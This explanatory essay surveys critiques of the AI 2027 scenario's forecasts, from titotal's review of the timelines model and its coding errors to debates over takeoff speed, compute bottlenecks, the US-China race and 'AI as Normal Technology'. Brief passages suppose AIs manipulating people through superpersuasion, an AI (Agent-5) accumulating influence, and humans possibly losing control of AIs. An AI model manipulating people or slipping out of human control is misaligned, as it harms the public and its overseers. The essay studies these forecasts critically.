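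The cause is superexponential growth. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so even infinitely many would finish by a fixed date. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and a superhuman coder is ten doublings away, as Jurkovic's inputs imply. A starting horizon about 1,000 times shorter adds ten more doublings. These would take 40 months at a constant pace, but only about 9 at the accelerating pace.

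| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time at a constant pace | Time on the accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 0.9 seconds | 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 183 months | 40 months |

These figures leave out the speed-up from AI research. On the accelerating curve, a shorter starting horizon can add at most 14 months.

Lifland replied at first that a median of 2035 was very different from one of 2027. He was right, but the reason for the difference supports Johnson. The superexponential runs make up 45% of Lifland's total and finish within a few years even when the horizon starts at 15 nanoseconds. The median therefore comes when another 5% of all runs have finished. Those runs come from the other 55%, the only ones that respond much to the starting horizon. Lifland later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when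 the horizon started very low.

On its blog, the team admitted that it had added the superexponential trend in a "quick-and-dirty" way that doesn't work for every starting point. A sloth's progress, for example, wouldn't be superexponential, and the reasons for expecting long tasks to become easier wouldn't apply to it. The team argued that this limitation didn't matter for a forecast starting in 2025.

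By December, the team had a fuller answer, which was that if doublings get shorter as AI improves, they must have been longer when AI was worse. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling. With the numbers above, a doubling ten steps below 15 minutes would take about 11 months instead of four, and the ten extra doublings would take about 75 months instead of 9.

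This defends the curve against the thought experiment, but it also shows how much the forecast depends on two guesses, the present doubling time and the 10%. In the superexponential runs, these nearly determine the date, regardless of what AI can do now or how good a superhuman coder has to be. Johnson's complaint about presentation was therefore fair. He thought it was bad science to mention such a powerful assumption only in a table. Lifland said he hadn't meant to hide it and agreed that it deserved more prominence. The team added that its preferred model, benchmarks and gaps, depended much less on this assumption.

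### Why this curve?

titotal is a computational physicist who says he is no expert on AI. He had been happy to ignore the scenario and wait for it to fail, but it kept spreading, and a YouTube video about it had millions of views. He therefore read the timelines supplement and its roughly 300 lines of code. He derived an equation for the time-horizon curve, since the write-up gave none, and plotted it against METR's 11 data points using the forecasters' median inputs. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors. The team later confirmed that using medians, instead of the full ranges, made little difference to the dates.

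"Superexponential" only means faster than exponential, so countless curves qualify. titotal examined the supplement's reasons for choosing its particular curve and found a mistake in one of them. Lifland and Jurkovic had written that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that allowing for this would make the trend look more superexponential. But if GPT-4 was released seven months after it was trained and newer models are released after only one, then GPT-4 was ready earlier than METR's graph shows and progress since then took longer than it appears, which makes the trend look less superexponential. The team withdrew the argument.

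METR's faster trend since 2024 was another reason. titotal answered that the speedup could be a one-time boost from training models to act as agents, or a new pace that would stay constant. The team agreed that the trend was weak evidence and said they relied more on their conceptual arguments.

The main one is that longer tasks require fewer new skills. Under the 10% rule, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes about 60% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal described it as "60% easier", which overstates the claim. He doubted the argument even for people. An amateur might get through a week's job by following tutorials, but a year's job needs someone with years of experience, and AIs have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. In his newsletter post *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz sided with Lifland, thinking that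 an AI able to work for a year and recover from its mistakes had already solved most of what makes two-year tasks difficult.

After Lifland's first reply, titotal gave a more concrete version of the objection. With median inputs, the superexponential curve goes from tasks that take 1,000 working years to tasks that take 10,000 in about five weeks. Nobody could add much computing power or data in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately. A person on a very long project can go back to university or find a mentor, but an AI would need retraining to learn as much, which titotal thought would take longer than five weeks.

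The forecast doesn't depend on that part of the curve, because it stops at Lifland's ten-year horizon or Jurkovic's 1.5 months. But with Lifland's requirement, the last doubling still takes only about four weeks, so he has to explain similarly sudden progress. His argument about general planning skills gives a reason to expect some acceleration, but not this much.

Lifland later checked the 10% figure against his own intuitions by estimating how hard various jumps were before working out what his estimates implied. His estimates for the jumps from one to four hours and from one to four weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. His estimates for the jumps from one to four weeks and from one to four years implied 30%. The 10% figure lies between these results, but they don't fit a constant percentage. He called this weak evidence, though better than most of what was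 available, and he found no equally simple curve that fit better.

### Running the model backwards

titotal's most useful test was to run the simulation into the past. With Jurkovic's numbers, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own guess was that AI assistants had sped up work on algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

The mismatch arose because the code mistakenly made the whole progress multiplier grow exponentially, instead of only the part above 1. The two versions give the same multiplier in early 2025 and when a superhuman coder arrives, but different ones between those points and before early 2025. In the table, "halfway" means half the progress needed to get from early 2025 to a superhuman coder.

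| Point in the simulation | Multiplier in the published code | Multiplier Lifland intended |
|---|---|---|
| Equally far before early 2025 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Early 2025 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Halfway to a superhuman coder | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.5 | 8.5 |

A multiplier of 0.40 would mean that early AI tools made researchers less than half as fast as they would have been without AI. The error also made projected progress too fast, and correcting it delays Lifland's median by nine months. This correction was the only direct fix to the model for which the AI Futures Project credited titotal alone. The team collected six people's estimates of how much past AI models had helped, then compared them with the corrected curve. The estimates differed somewhat from the curve, but within their uncertainty.

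Johnson had raised a related worry about counting the same evidence twice. If AI is already speeding up research, that might explain METR's faster trend, and the trend then couldn't also be evidence for a separate superexponential effect. Lifland replied that the two effects are distinct, which doesn't fully answer the objection. But in the corrected model, the speedup is too small to explain the trend. A multiplier of 1.1 on algorithms, which account for about half of progress, makes total progress only 5% faster, far too little to halve the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5. The published code implied a much larger change since 2022, so Johnson had more reason for suspicion than he would have had with the corrected model.

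titotal also compared the simulated time horizons with METR's past results. The exponential curve fit passably and the superexponential one badly, though the forecasters gave the two similar weight. After the team corrected the code, the superexponential curve fit much better and the exponential one worse. The reason is that the mistake had slowed down the simulated past. This happened to help an exponential curve whose doublings were too fast for the early data, and it hurt a curve that was already slow in its early years. The team called the good fit largely luck, since nobody had tried running the model backwards before publication.

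Mowshowitz thought titotal asked too much here, because the superexponential curves describe the future and needn't match the past. That defence is reasonable for AI's help with research, which barely existed in 2022, but weaker for the time-horizon trend, since Lifland and Jurkovic had cited METR's past results as a reason to expect acceleration. The data don't settle much either way, because METR's early points come from a different set of tasks and the team gives them less weight.

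### Numbers without a range

titotal criticised the forecasters for entering the starting horizon and the 10% as single figures instead of ranges. The first hardly matters, for the reason Johnson had found. With Lifland's requirement and a first doubling of 4.5 months, cutting the starting horizon in half adds less than a month on the superexponential curve.

Plausible disagreement about the 10% figure alone moves the result by almost two years. Sixteen doublings take 50 months if each takes 5% less time than the last, 37 months at 10%, and 28 months at 15%. Lifland told Johnson that the team had once tried a range of values and that it hadn't seemed to make a big difference, though he had only judged this by eye. He put a range into the next version of the model.

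Mowshowitz agreed that the forecast needed more uncertainty almost everywhere, but pointed out that this meant AI might arrive sooner as well as later. One of his readers replied that there was little room for earlier dates, since a superhuman coder could arrive at most two years before mid-2027 but could arrive decades after it.

### The second model

Lifland preferred the benchmarks and gaps model, which starts from RE-Bench. The critic titotal thought it was worse in many ways, because it had more parts and little evidence for them.

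titotal first tried to reproduce the S-shaped curve that the forecasters had drawn through past RE-Bench scores. When he fitted the ceiling to the data, it came out close to the scores AIs had already reached, so no AI would ever reach 1.5, the score the forecast requires. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. They wrote that changing it made little difference, but they had tried only values well above 1.5. Lifland had the better argument about the ceiling itself, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and some people score higher, so a ceiling of around 0.5 makes no sense unless something specific to AI limits its scores. titotal's point was that nobody can tell from early scores where an S-curve will level off, and he didn't believe in the low ceiling either.

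titotal then found that the simulation never used the curve. The forecasters had instead entered their own estimates of when AI would master the benchmark. Lifland's 80% range was several years wider than the fitted curve's, which ran from early 2026 to early 2027. titotal at first accused the team of leaving these estimates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. The team said it had adjusted the curve by judgement, which it considers good practice, and it rewrote the text to make this clear.

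titotal also asked why the benchmark was there at all. The forecasters had to guess the date of mastery, then guess the time horizon, doubling time and research speed on that date, when METR's data would have let them start from the present. The team basically agreed. It had built this part before METR published its time horizons and had run out of time to rework it.

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of about 80 on the horizon a superhuman coder needs, yet both chose half a month for the intermediate milestone in this model. Mowshowitz found this more worrying than titotal did. Part of the explanation is that "time horizon" means something different in each model. In benchmarks and gaps, top experts set the task times, and they work perhaps five times faster than METR's testers. The write-up hadn't mentioned this difference.

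Lifland had also assumed a three-month doubling time when he estimated the gap for complex code, although doublings in the superexponential runs would be shorter by then. titotal calculated that the doubling time would be 1.2 months after eight doublings. Measured in working hours, the milestone is only five or six doublings away, which gives about 1.7 months, so the inconsistency is real but smaller than titotal thought. The team accepted that he might be right.

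### The graph in the scenario

The box beside the scenario's March 2027 chapter contains a graph of AI's time horizon rising steeply towards a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo posted a version of it on Twitter, and Alexander used another when he told his readers how OpenAI's newest models had performed. But titotal found that the curve did not come from the timelines model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out METR's two oldest models, which made the fit look better. Separately, Alexander had mislabelled a graph of 50% time horizons as 80% time horizons, and he corrected it when titotal told him.

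Lifland had planned to use a real run of the model before the launch, but he ran out of time. Much later, the team discovered that the curve didn't match its caption, because another coding mistake had applied the 15% to doublings of the *logarithm* of the horizon. As a result, the curve was at the edge of what the model's runs produced, and its horizons in 2025 were too long.

The team apologised but thought titotal made too much of this. It argued that it had never said the graph came from the model. The caption did not say so, but the text above it began with the words "In our timelines forecast", so most readers would have assumed that the graph was the model's output.

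The team also argued that the mistake had understated its case. The model's central run predicted shorter horizons for 2025 than the graph did, so OpenAI's results would have looked like even stronger evidence for short timelines if compared with that run. That is correct, but results well above the central run would also have meant that the model's forecast was wrong. Alexander would have had to tell his readers that AI was moving faster than the team had predicted, but he told them that the prediction was coming true.

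### Six futures from the same data

titotal next fitted two curves to METR's 11 points. One was the team's superexponential curve, with each doubling taking about 8% less time than the last. The other was a curve of his own that accelerates more gently. They fit the past almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives a few months.

He then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, and read off when they would reach the two forecasters' requirements.

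| What happens to time horizons | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The team's superexponential curve, with AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| titotal's gently accelerating curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
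| Progress levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

He endorsed none of these, so the table isn't a forecast of later dates. Most of his curves still reach a superhuman coder within ten years. He used them to show that the data don't settle which curve to choose, and the two sides agreed on this. The AI Futures Project said the passage would have fit on its own blog. Mowshowitz thought that if anything it understated the uncertainty.

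If the data can't be used to determine which curve is right, the case for a superhuman coder in 2027 rests on the arguments for superexponential growth, and people who reject those arguments have little reason to accept the date. Lifland wrote in his first reply that without superexponential growth, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly lower, though still above 10% if one accepted his other choices.

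### What Lifland changed, and what he didn't

By the time titotal's critique appeared, Lifland had revised the model. The new version was labelled May 2025 but went up on the website on 8 June without an announcement, for which he apologised. The median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was now 2029 in the time-horizon model and 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, with a roughly 25% to 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. The other members of the team hadn't yet studied the new version closely.

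The revision changed when superexponential growth could begin. It now had a 25% chance of beginning immediately, and there was a 10% chance that doublings slowed instead. In the remaining 65% of cases, growth was exponential until AI reached some longer horizon, then superexponential. Lifland also added detail about the supply of researchers and the accumulation of past research.

titotal welcomed the new range for the 10% but couldn't see why acceleration should start late. Lifland explained that the case for it is stronger for long tasks, so the delayed start suits his argument better than the original curve did. titotal was on firmer ground when he complained that Lifland had added many equations without explaining them or testing them on past data. The revision also still contained the mistake in the progress multiplier.

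In his first reply, Lifland wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly move the team's overall median. He later crossed this out and wrote that it plausibly would. He didn't give way on three points:

- He would keep modelling effects for which there was little data, because leaving them out would also be a guess.
- He would keep adjusting fitted curves by judgement when he had reason to think them wrong.
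- He still found superexponential growth likely. By December he and Kokotajlo thought they should have given it *more* than 45%, even though their forecasts had become later overall.

The team also denied that a model with such mistakes was "bad", and said errors of this size were normal in the field. Kokotajlo recalled a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI whose median estimate of the computing power needed to run a transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which Kokotajlo thought far too high. He added that correcting some inputs to an influential earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson moved its median from around 2040 to around 2030. These examples suggest that Lifland and Jurkovic were no more careless than their colleagues, but also that nobody should rely heavily on the median of any such model until outsiders have tested it.

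Mowshowitz went through the whole critique, though he didn't check titotal's algebra, and concluded that it challenged "only the price" of the forecast and left its basic findings intact. He meant that AI might still automate its own development as the team described, but later. He acknowledged that the date was what everyone was there to discuss, since a timelines model exists to produce one. His own median was substantially after 2027, though he found that year "totally plausible". If he were building the model, he would use something close to the simpler time-horizon version, with more uncertainty about how strong the acceleration is and when it starts, and would treat the list of gaps as an aid to intuition.

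### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's last objection was to how people used the forecast. In physics, he wrote, a model needs strong conceptual support or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. He had seen people base life decisions on AI 2027. He recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and he declined to offer a forecast of his own because it would probably be shaky too.

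Lifland answered that people can't avoid acting on some estimate of when AGI will arrive. Law school, for example, costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades, so a student who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming it is far away. He also found the advice to plan for extreme uncertainty hard to apply. It could mean giving AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years, or giving some weight to AI company executives who expect it soon, and these lead to very different plans. He considered his model the "least bad" one available, and thought publishing it let others see his reasoning and improve on it.

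He is right that everyone needs an estimate, but that doesn't mean this model improves one. A LessWrong reader told him that a forecast isn't good just because it is better than others. The reader added that if the forecasters choose the function and set its most sensitive inputs by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland accepted that so many free choices were a reason for distrust. But he pointed out that METR's results had constrained some of them, and that building the model had changed his own mind and Kokotajlo's. Those changes of mind are the best evidence that the exercise did more than illustrate what they already believed.

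On the Effective Altruism Forum, *The practical value of flawed models* accepted titotal's technical points. Its author had already tried the simulation with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious. But the author thought most people were underreacting to AI, and that the few who had saved less or postponed having children because of AI 2027 were hedging reasonably. The author also thought a student who leaves university to work on AI safety will probably be fine even if AGI is decades away.

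These examples don't do much to justify the model, because anyone who thinks AGI might well arrive within their lifetime could justify the same steps without a forecast for 2027. The post's argument about government policy depends more on dates. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 years might first build up expertise in industry. If no plan works well in both cases, even rough evidence about timing is valuable, and so are corrections, especially one that moves the median more than two years later.

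Others on the forum replied that a bad model can be worse than none. One commenter gave as examples the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and a paper on government debt that helped justify austerity in Europe before critics found a spreadsheet error. Another understood titotal to be recommending a wide range of models, including some in which progress stalls, with very little weight on AI 2027's.

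Another suggestion was to keep the model but report its results less precisely. A forecaster who can't say why an input should be 40 and not 50 could run the model with both numbers and publish a range of medians. A reader of *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* defended a similar approach, in which people prepare for the worst of several plausible forecasts. This reader still thought the team "much less wrong" than its critic, because building a model rules out some of those forecasts.

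The dispute was partly about how the forecast was labelled. Lifland conceded that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the supplements as a reason to take the scenario seriously, and that people could misunderstand this. He had hesitated to add a prominent warning because outsiders might then dismiss the forecast as useless, and he wondered whether his hesitation was motivated reasoning. The team eventually added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. If it had appeared in April 2025, it would have answered much of titotal's complaint about false rigour, though not his complaints about the model.

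titotal's own labelling annoyed Mowshowitz, who thanked him for an excellent critique but disliked the word "bad" in its title. Mowshowitz quoted a defence by Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher. Nanda argued that many people read only titles, and that titotal wanted to tell them that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a reader added that titotal had talked to the authors at length before publishing.

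The economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued for years that warnings of AI doom needed formal models and traditional peer review, saw the episode as vindication. Mowshowitz found this absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote, since an outsider had examined the code, found errors and got them corrected. One of his readers objected that journals review work before they publish it, whereas most people who will ever read AI 2027 had already read it when titotal's critique appeared.

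The reader's point is strong, because the scenario reached a huge audience within weeks. But the team had shown drafts to many reviewers before publication, and the mistake in the multiplier still remained until somebody ran the code backwards. A journal's referees might have asked for that test, or might never have opened the code. titotal opened it only because the scenario had become too popular to ignore.

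## Answering objections to the rest of the scenario

A reader could accept every date in the timelines forecast and still doubt what comes after it. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months and stays ahead of every rival. In the race ending, factories are making a million robots a month about a year later. Many critics focused on these later steps, and the AI Futures Project answered several of them in its post on early reactions.

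### Can research go 250 times faster?

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast first estimates how long people would need to reach superintelligence without AI's help or extra computing power, then how much AI would speed up the work. Two milestones come between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. A superhuman AI researcher does the job of the best human researcher, but faster and at low cost. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than any human. Steve Newman collected the median estimates in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025).

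| Step | Years for humans alone | Speed-up from AI during the step | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 to 25 times | 4.1 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the speed-up grows by a constant percentage with each unit of progress. On that assumption, about 117 years of human research would take nine and a half months, close to the nine months in the story.

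Newman thought that speed-ups this large left no room for even one weak spot. He appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about jobs in which only some of the work gets faster. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose AI speeds up 95% of research 250 times. The work then takes 0.05 + 0.95/250, or 0.0538, of the time it used to, so research as a whole goes only about 19 times faster. At that pace, the last 95 years of research would take five years instead of two months. Leaving even 0.4% of the work unchanged would cut the speed-up from 250 to about 125.

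Newman expected some of the work to stay slow, because making a better model involves much more than running experiments. People also collect and clean data, design tests and manage training runs, and they may need specialists to judge a model's work in fields such as law.

The takeoff forecast had already addressed this objection. It argued that even if AI couldn't make experiments run any faster, it could more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better ones. Newman replied that research has too many separate parts for a strength in one to make up for every weakness in the others. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he imagined 200 activities, ten of which AI barely helps with. If each of those ten makes up 0.1% of the work, together they limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 100.

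Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that Newman's argument didn't fit the forecast's milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is better than the best people at everything their research requires, so by definition no human task remains to slow it down. He compared this to pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no computing power. He would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster if a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times normal speed. The AI Futures Project endorsed his reply.

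Newman accepted the point about definitions and, in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), withdrew the objection as he had stated it. He explained that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean something that does the work of a person with that job title. But the broader definition makes the milestone harder to reach. If a superhuman AI researcher has to beat people at nearly everything, companies must build something close to a general superhuman AI without such a researcher's help. Newman's doubt is therefore now about when the takeoff begins rather than about the takeoff itself.

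Lifland expected this to matter less, because he thought AI would master the different parts of research at about the same time. But he admitted that the team hadn't properly justified another step, from excelling at AI research to excelling at everything else, because they had never got around to it.

### The shortage of computing power

Greenblatt left one bottleneck unresolved. AI research needs computing power to test ideas, and a larger workforce doesn't bring more chips. He thought better judgement and flawless execution might make experiments over 100 times more useful. The median employee of an AI company is perhaps 10 times worse at using computing power than the best one. An AI ahead of the best employee by two such gaps would be 10 × 10, or 100, times better than that employee. He saw no sign of the gains slowing within the human range, but that doesn't show how far they continue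 beyond it.

The team's own model includes a severe shortage. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, multiplying the research workforce by 1,000, with every worker as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times faster. The later 250-fold and 2,000-fold speed-ups require AIs much better than any human researcher, so they depend even more on guesses like Greenblatt's.

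On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander made the general case for what he called the "software-only singularity". Sceptics, he wrote, expect a shortage of computing power to limit how fast AI improves, and factories and regulations to limit how fast it changes the economy. If both limits hold, AI and the economy improve each other gradually over decades. *AI 2027* rejects the first limit, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips and have supplied about half of AI's progress since 2020. On that estimate, if algorithms improved 10 times faster, AI overall would progress 5 times faster, even with a fixed supply of chips.

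Alexander accepted that researchers need chips to find better algorithms, but thought that intelligence would still help in many small ways, since the same researchers would surely get more done if they thought faster. The team had also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. He expected these small gains to compound into a takeoff of about a year.

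The survey is evidence that AI assistants would help, but "somewhat faster" is far less than 25 times faster. A reader offered Newman a better argument for a large effect. A company with as much computing power as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, all of them mediocre and 100 times slower than normal, would probably make far less progress, so the reader argued that a company with more, better and faster researchers should make far more. Newman still worried about parts of the work that thinking and coding don't speed up. The argument also assumes that adding researchers helps as much as losing them hurts, which may not be true once chips are the main constraint.

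### From the data centre to the factory

If the software-only argument is right, the world will have data centres full of superintelligences but an economy that has hardly changed. In *AI 2027*, the superintelligences then transform industry in about a year. Alexander openly doubted his colleagues on this point, but he said they had researched it well and that he could object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

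To show that industry can change quickly, Alexander described Willow Run, a bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. The project had nearly unlimited money, government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. Alexander argued that a superintelligence could get all of these. Investors would rush to fund it, and a government racing against China couldn't afford a long delay. OpenAI could get Ford's manufacturing ability by buying the company, since it was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined.

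He therefore found a three-year transformation a reasonable comparison. He doubted the next step, the claim that if officials in the 1940s could do it in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one. Willow Run gives little support for that step, because Ford was mass-producing a bomber that already existed, whereas the AIs would have to design many of their robots first.

During a question session on Astral Codex Ten, a reader pointed out that computing power in the scenario grows only 2.25 times a year and still depends on Taiwan, yet robots, weapons and medicine advance at enormous speed from 2028. Another reader explained that chip-making relies on unwritten knowledge gained on the job. Samsung, for example, gets usable chips about 50% of the time on processes where TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, gets over 80%. The first reader asked why robot factories wouldn't need the same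 kind of knowledge.

The second reader then made the best case he could for the scenario. The Manhattan Project went from producing milligrams of enriched uranium in 1943 to about 69 kilograms a month in 1946, and a data centre could hold many times as much scientific talent as the project had. Even so, he doubted that AI would achieve anything similar by 2028. If making robots is as hard to learn as making chips, the economy will change years later than in the story. People would then have more time to react, but only if they still controlled the AIs.

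### Would one company lead?

Max Harms wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027* for a series of signed essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He shares most of the team's fears and expects events to go only slightly more slowly than in the scenario. He doubts OpenBrain's long lead and expects the American companies to keep releasing their best models, because they need to attract staff and investors.

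The AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that a fast intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a large gap. The arithmetic supports this, since at 50 times the normal pace a company makes over eight years' worth of algorithmic progress in two months.

But the leader benefits only if it can keep its discoveries secret. In *Why America Wins*, the team itself made Harms's point that companies constantly learn each other's methods. In the scenario, OpenBrain tightens its security and keeps its best models in-house, which would help. Harms's closer race still seems the better guess for the period before the intelligence explosion, and nobody knows how well secrecy would work during it.

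### Would America stay ahead of China?

Harms also disliked the idea that China suddenly "wakes up" in 2026. He thought China was content to follow closely, and would rather steal algorithms than use up its spies to steal a finished model. He wrote that by August 2027 a centralised Chinese project might have caught up with the scattered American companies or even overtaken them. He expected President Trump to be much less predictable than the story's president. The team answered that the administration's recent decision to stop China from buying H20 chips showed that it sometimes took good advice about AI.

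The team published *Why America Wins* because so many people doubted the American lead in AI. Alexander lists it on Astral Codex Ten among the posts he wrote or co-wrote. The team estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. American export controls also made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

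In the scenario, America leads China by only three to six months despite having five times as much computing power. The team explained that the lead depends on how much computing power a single project has. Google had about 15% of the world's total, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, barely 1%. In the scenario, China puts 10% of the world's total into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much.

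Critics objected that China has more researchers. The team replied that algorithms leak between countries, that America attracts talent from around the world, and that having two to four times as many researchers would barely help China if 1,000 times the workforce speeds up progress only 25-fold. That last argument is weaker than it sounds. If every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same percentage, that percentage is about 38%. Four times as many researchers would then improve algorithms about 90% faster, which could matter in a close race.

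The forecast also depends heavily on when the intelligence explosion happens. The team thought China might make large numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if America enforced its export controls poorly, or by the late 2030s if it enforced them well. The team agreed that China would be in a strong position if the explosion came in the 2030s. Lifland's median for AGI was already 2031 when the scenario appeared, so by his own forecast there was about an even chance that the explosion would come too late for much of this argument to apply.

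ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* disputes how much total computing power matters. Companies use only a fraction of theirs to train their best models, so China can build competitive models with less. China is at a disadvantage in offering AI widely and trying many approaches. This disadvantage would matter more during an intelligence explosion, because companies would need chips to run AI researchers and test those researchers' ideas. Alexander has continued to stress the gap, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that America had 10 times as much computing power as China and that its advantage was growing.

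### Tariffs, investors and the public

Azeem Azhar, who writes the Exponential View newsletter, worried that Trump's tariffs would disrupt the timeline. He calculated that they could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15% to 17% or more. The AI Futures Project accepted his figure but said the computing power behind the largest AI was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, about six weeks of growth would offset a 17% rise in cost. The team allowed for a delay of perhaps a few months.

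This answer works well for the tariffs but less well for a recession, which the team also expected to cause only a fixed percentage loss. The fourfold growth depends partly on companies spending more every year. One of Alexander's readers pointed to the dotcom crash and suggested that a single bad quarter could make shareholders demand cuts. If spending stopped growing, the fourfold growth would slow, and the delay would lengthen for as long as the slump lasted.

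Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expected AI progress to slow itself down. He argued that as AI becomes important, startups turn into cautious corporate suppliers, serving customers uses up chips that could have gone to research, and the public turns against the technology. The AI Futures Project agreed that these effects were real, but answered that in its scenario most of the progress happens out of public view, before AI has spread much further. Leicht had predicted this reply, and argued that companies can't raise ever larger sums without successful products.

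The team answered that investors would need to wait only about a year and that private demonstrations could keep them interested. Safe Superintelligence, a startup, was already worth $30 billion without having made a product, so investors will pay for promise. But a company doing the research in the scenario would cost far more to run. The reply also relies on a fast takeoff. Alexander later gave a median of four years for the step from AGI to an AI better than top human geniuses in most fields, which would give Leicht's three effects much more time to work.

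The presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the story underestimated how angry people would be about AIs that can hack on their own. The team stood by its forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. It pointed out that climate change, which worries many people, had recently scored 1%. This shows that a widespread worry can score low in the poll, but anger about an issue can still affect politics when few people call it the country's most important problem.

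### Superpersuasion

Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, discussed on their podcast whether AI could manipulate people. Silver said that good players don't let others manipulate them. Konnikova answered that resisting manipulation is easy in poker, where everyone knows the others are opponents, but harder in life, where people have to stay open to real alliances.

Alexander wrote that the team had argued about whether to include *superpersuasion*, meaning persuasive ability beyond that of the best humans, and weakly predicted that it was possible. He described charm as an ordinary skill that some people learn faster than others, and placed Bill Clinton at the far end of a bell curve, like the sprinter Usain Bolt. If people had reached the highest speed nature allows, many athletes would be bunched at that speed, but Bolt stands out. Alexander thought Clinton was unlikely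 to have reached the limit of charisma for the same reason.

This is a good reason to doubt that the best human marks the limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. Unlike sprinting, persuasion depends on a listener, who can become suspicious or leave. The uncertainty barely weakens the forecast, because Alexander and the team both said that the outcome would hardly change without superpersuasion, and in the race ending Agent-5 gains most of its influence by being useful.

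### AI as normal technology

The strongest rival to the scenario is the account of technological change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Published in the same month as *AI 2027*, the essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI affects the world only after several slow steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. A breakthrough in the first step doesn't remove the limits on the others. When electricity came to American factories, its benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

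Adoption is even slower when the stakes are high. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which can't help warn a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. AI also learns more slowly when it needs real-world experience. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing millions of times.

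Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They focus on power, which people gain from their tools, so they compare AI with people who use AI. They predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that people could therefore keep control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, even without solving alignment.

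Alexander answered in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which presents the team's views, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as his. He argued that the most aggressive users, not hospitals and courts, determine how fast a technology spreads. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which sounded right to Alexander, a doctor. Another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. In any case, the scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

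He attacked the other limits as well:

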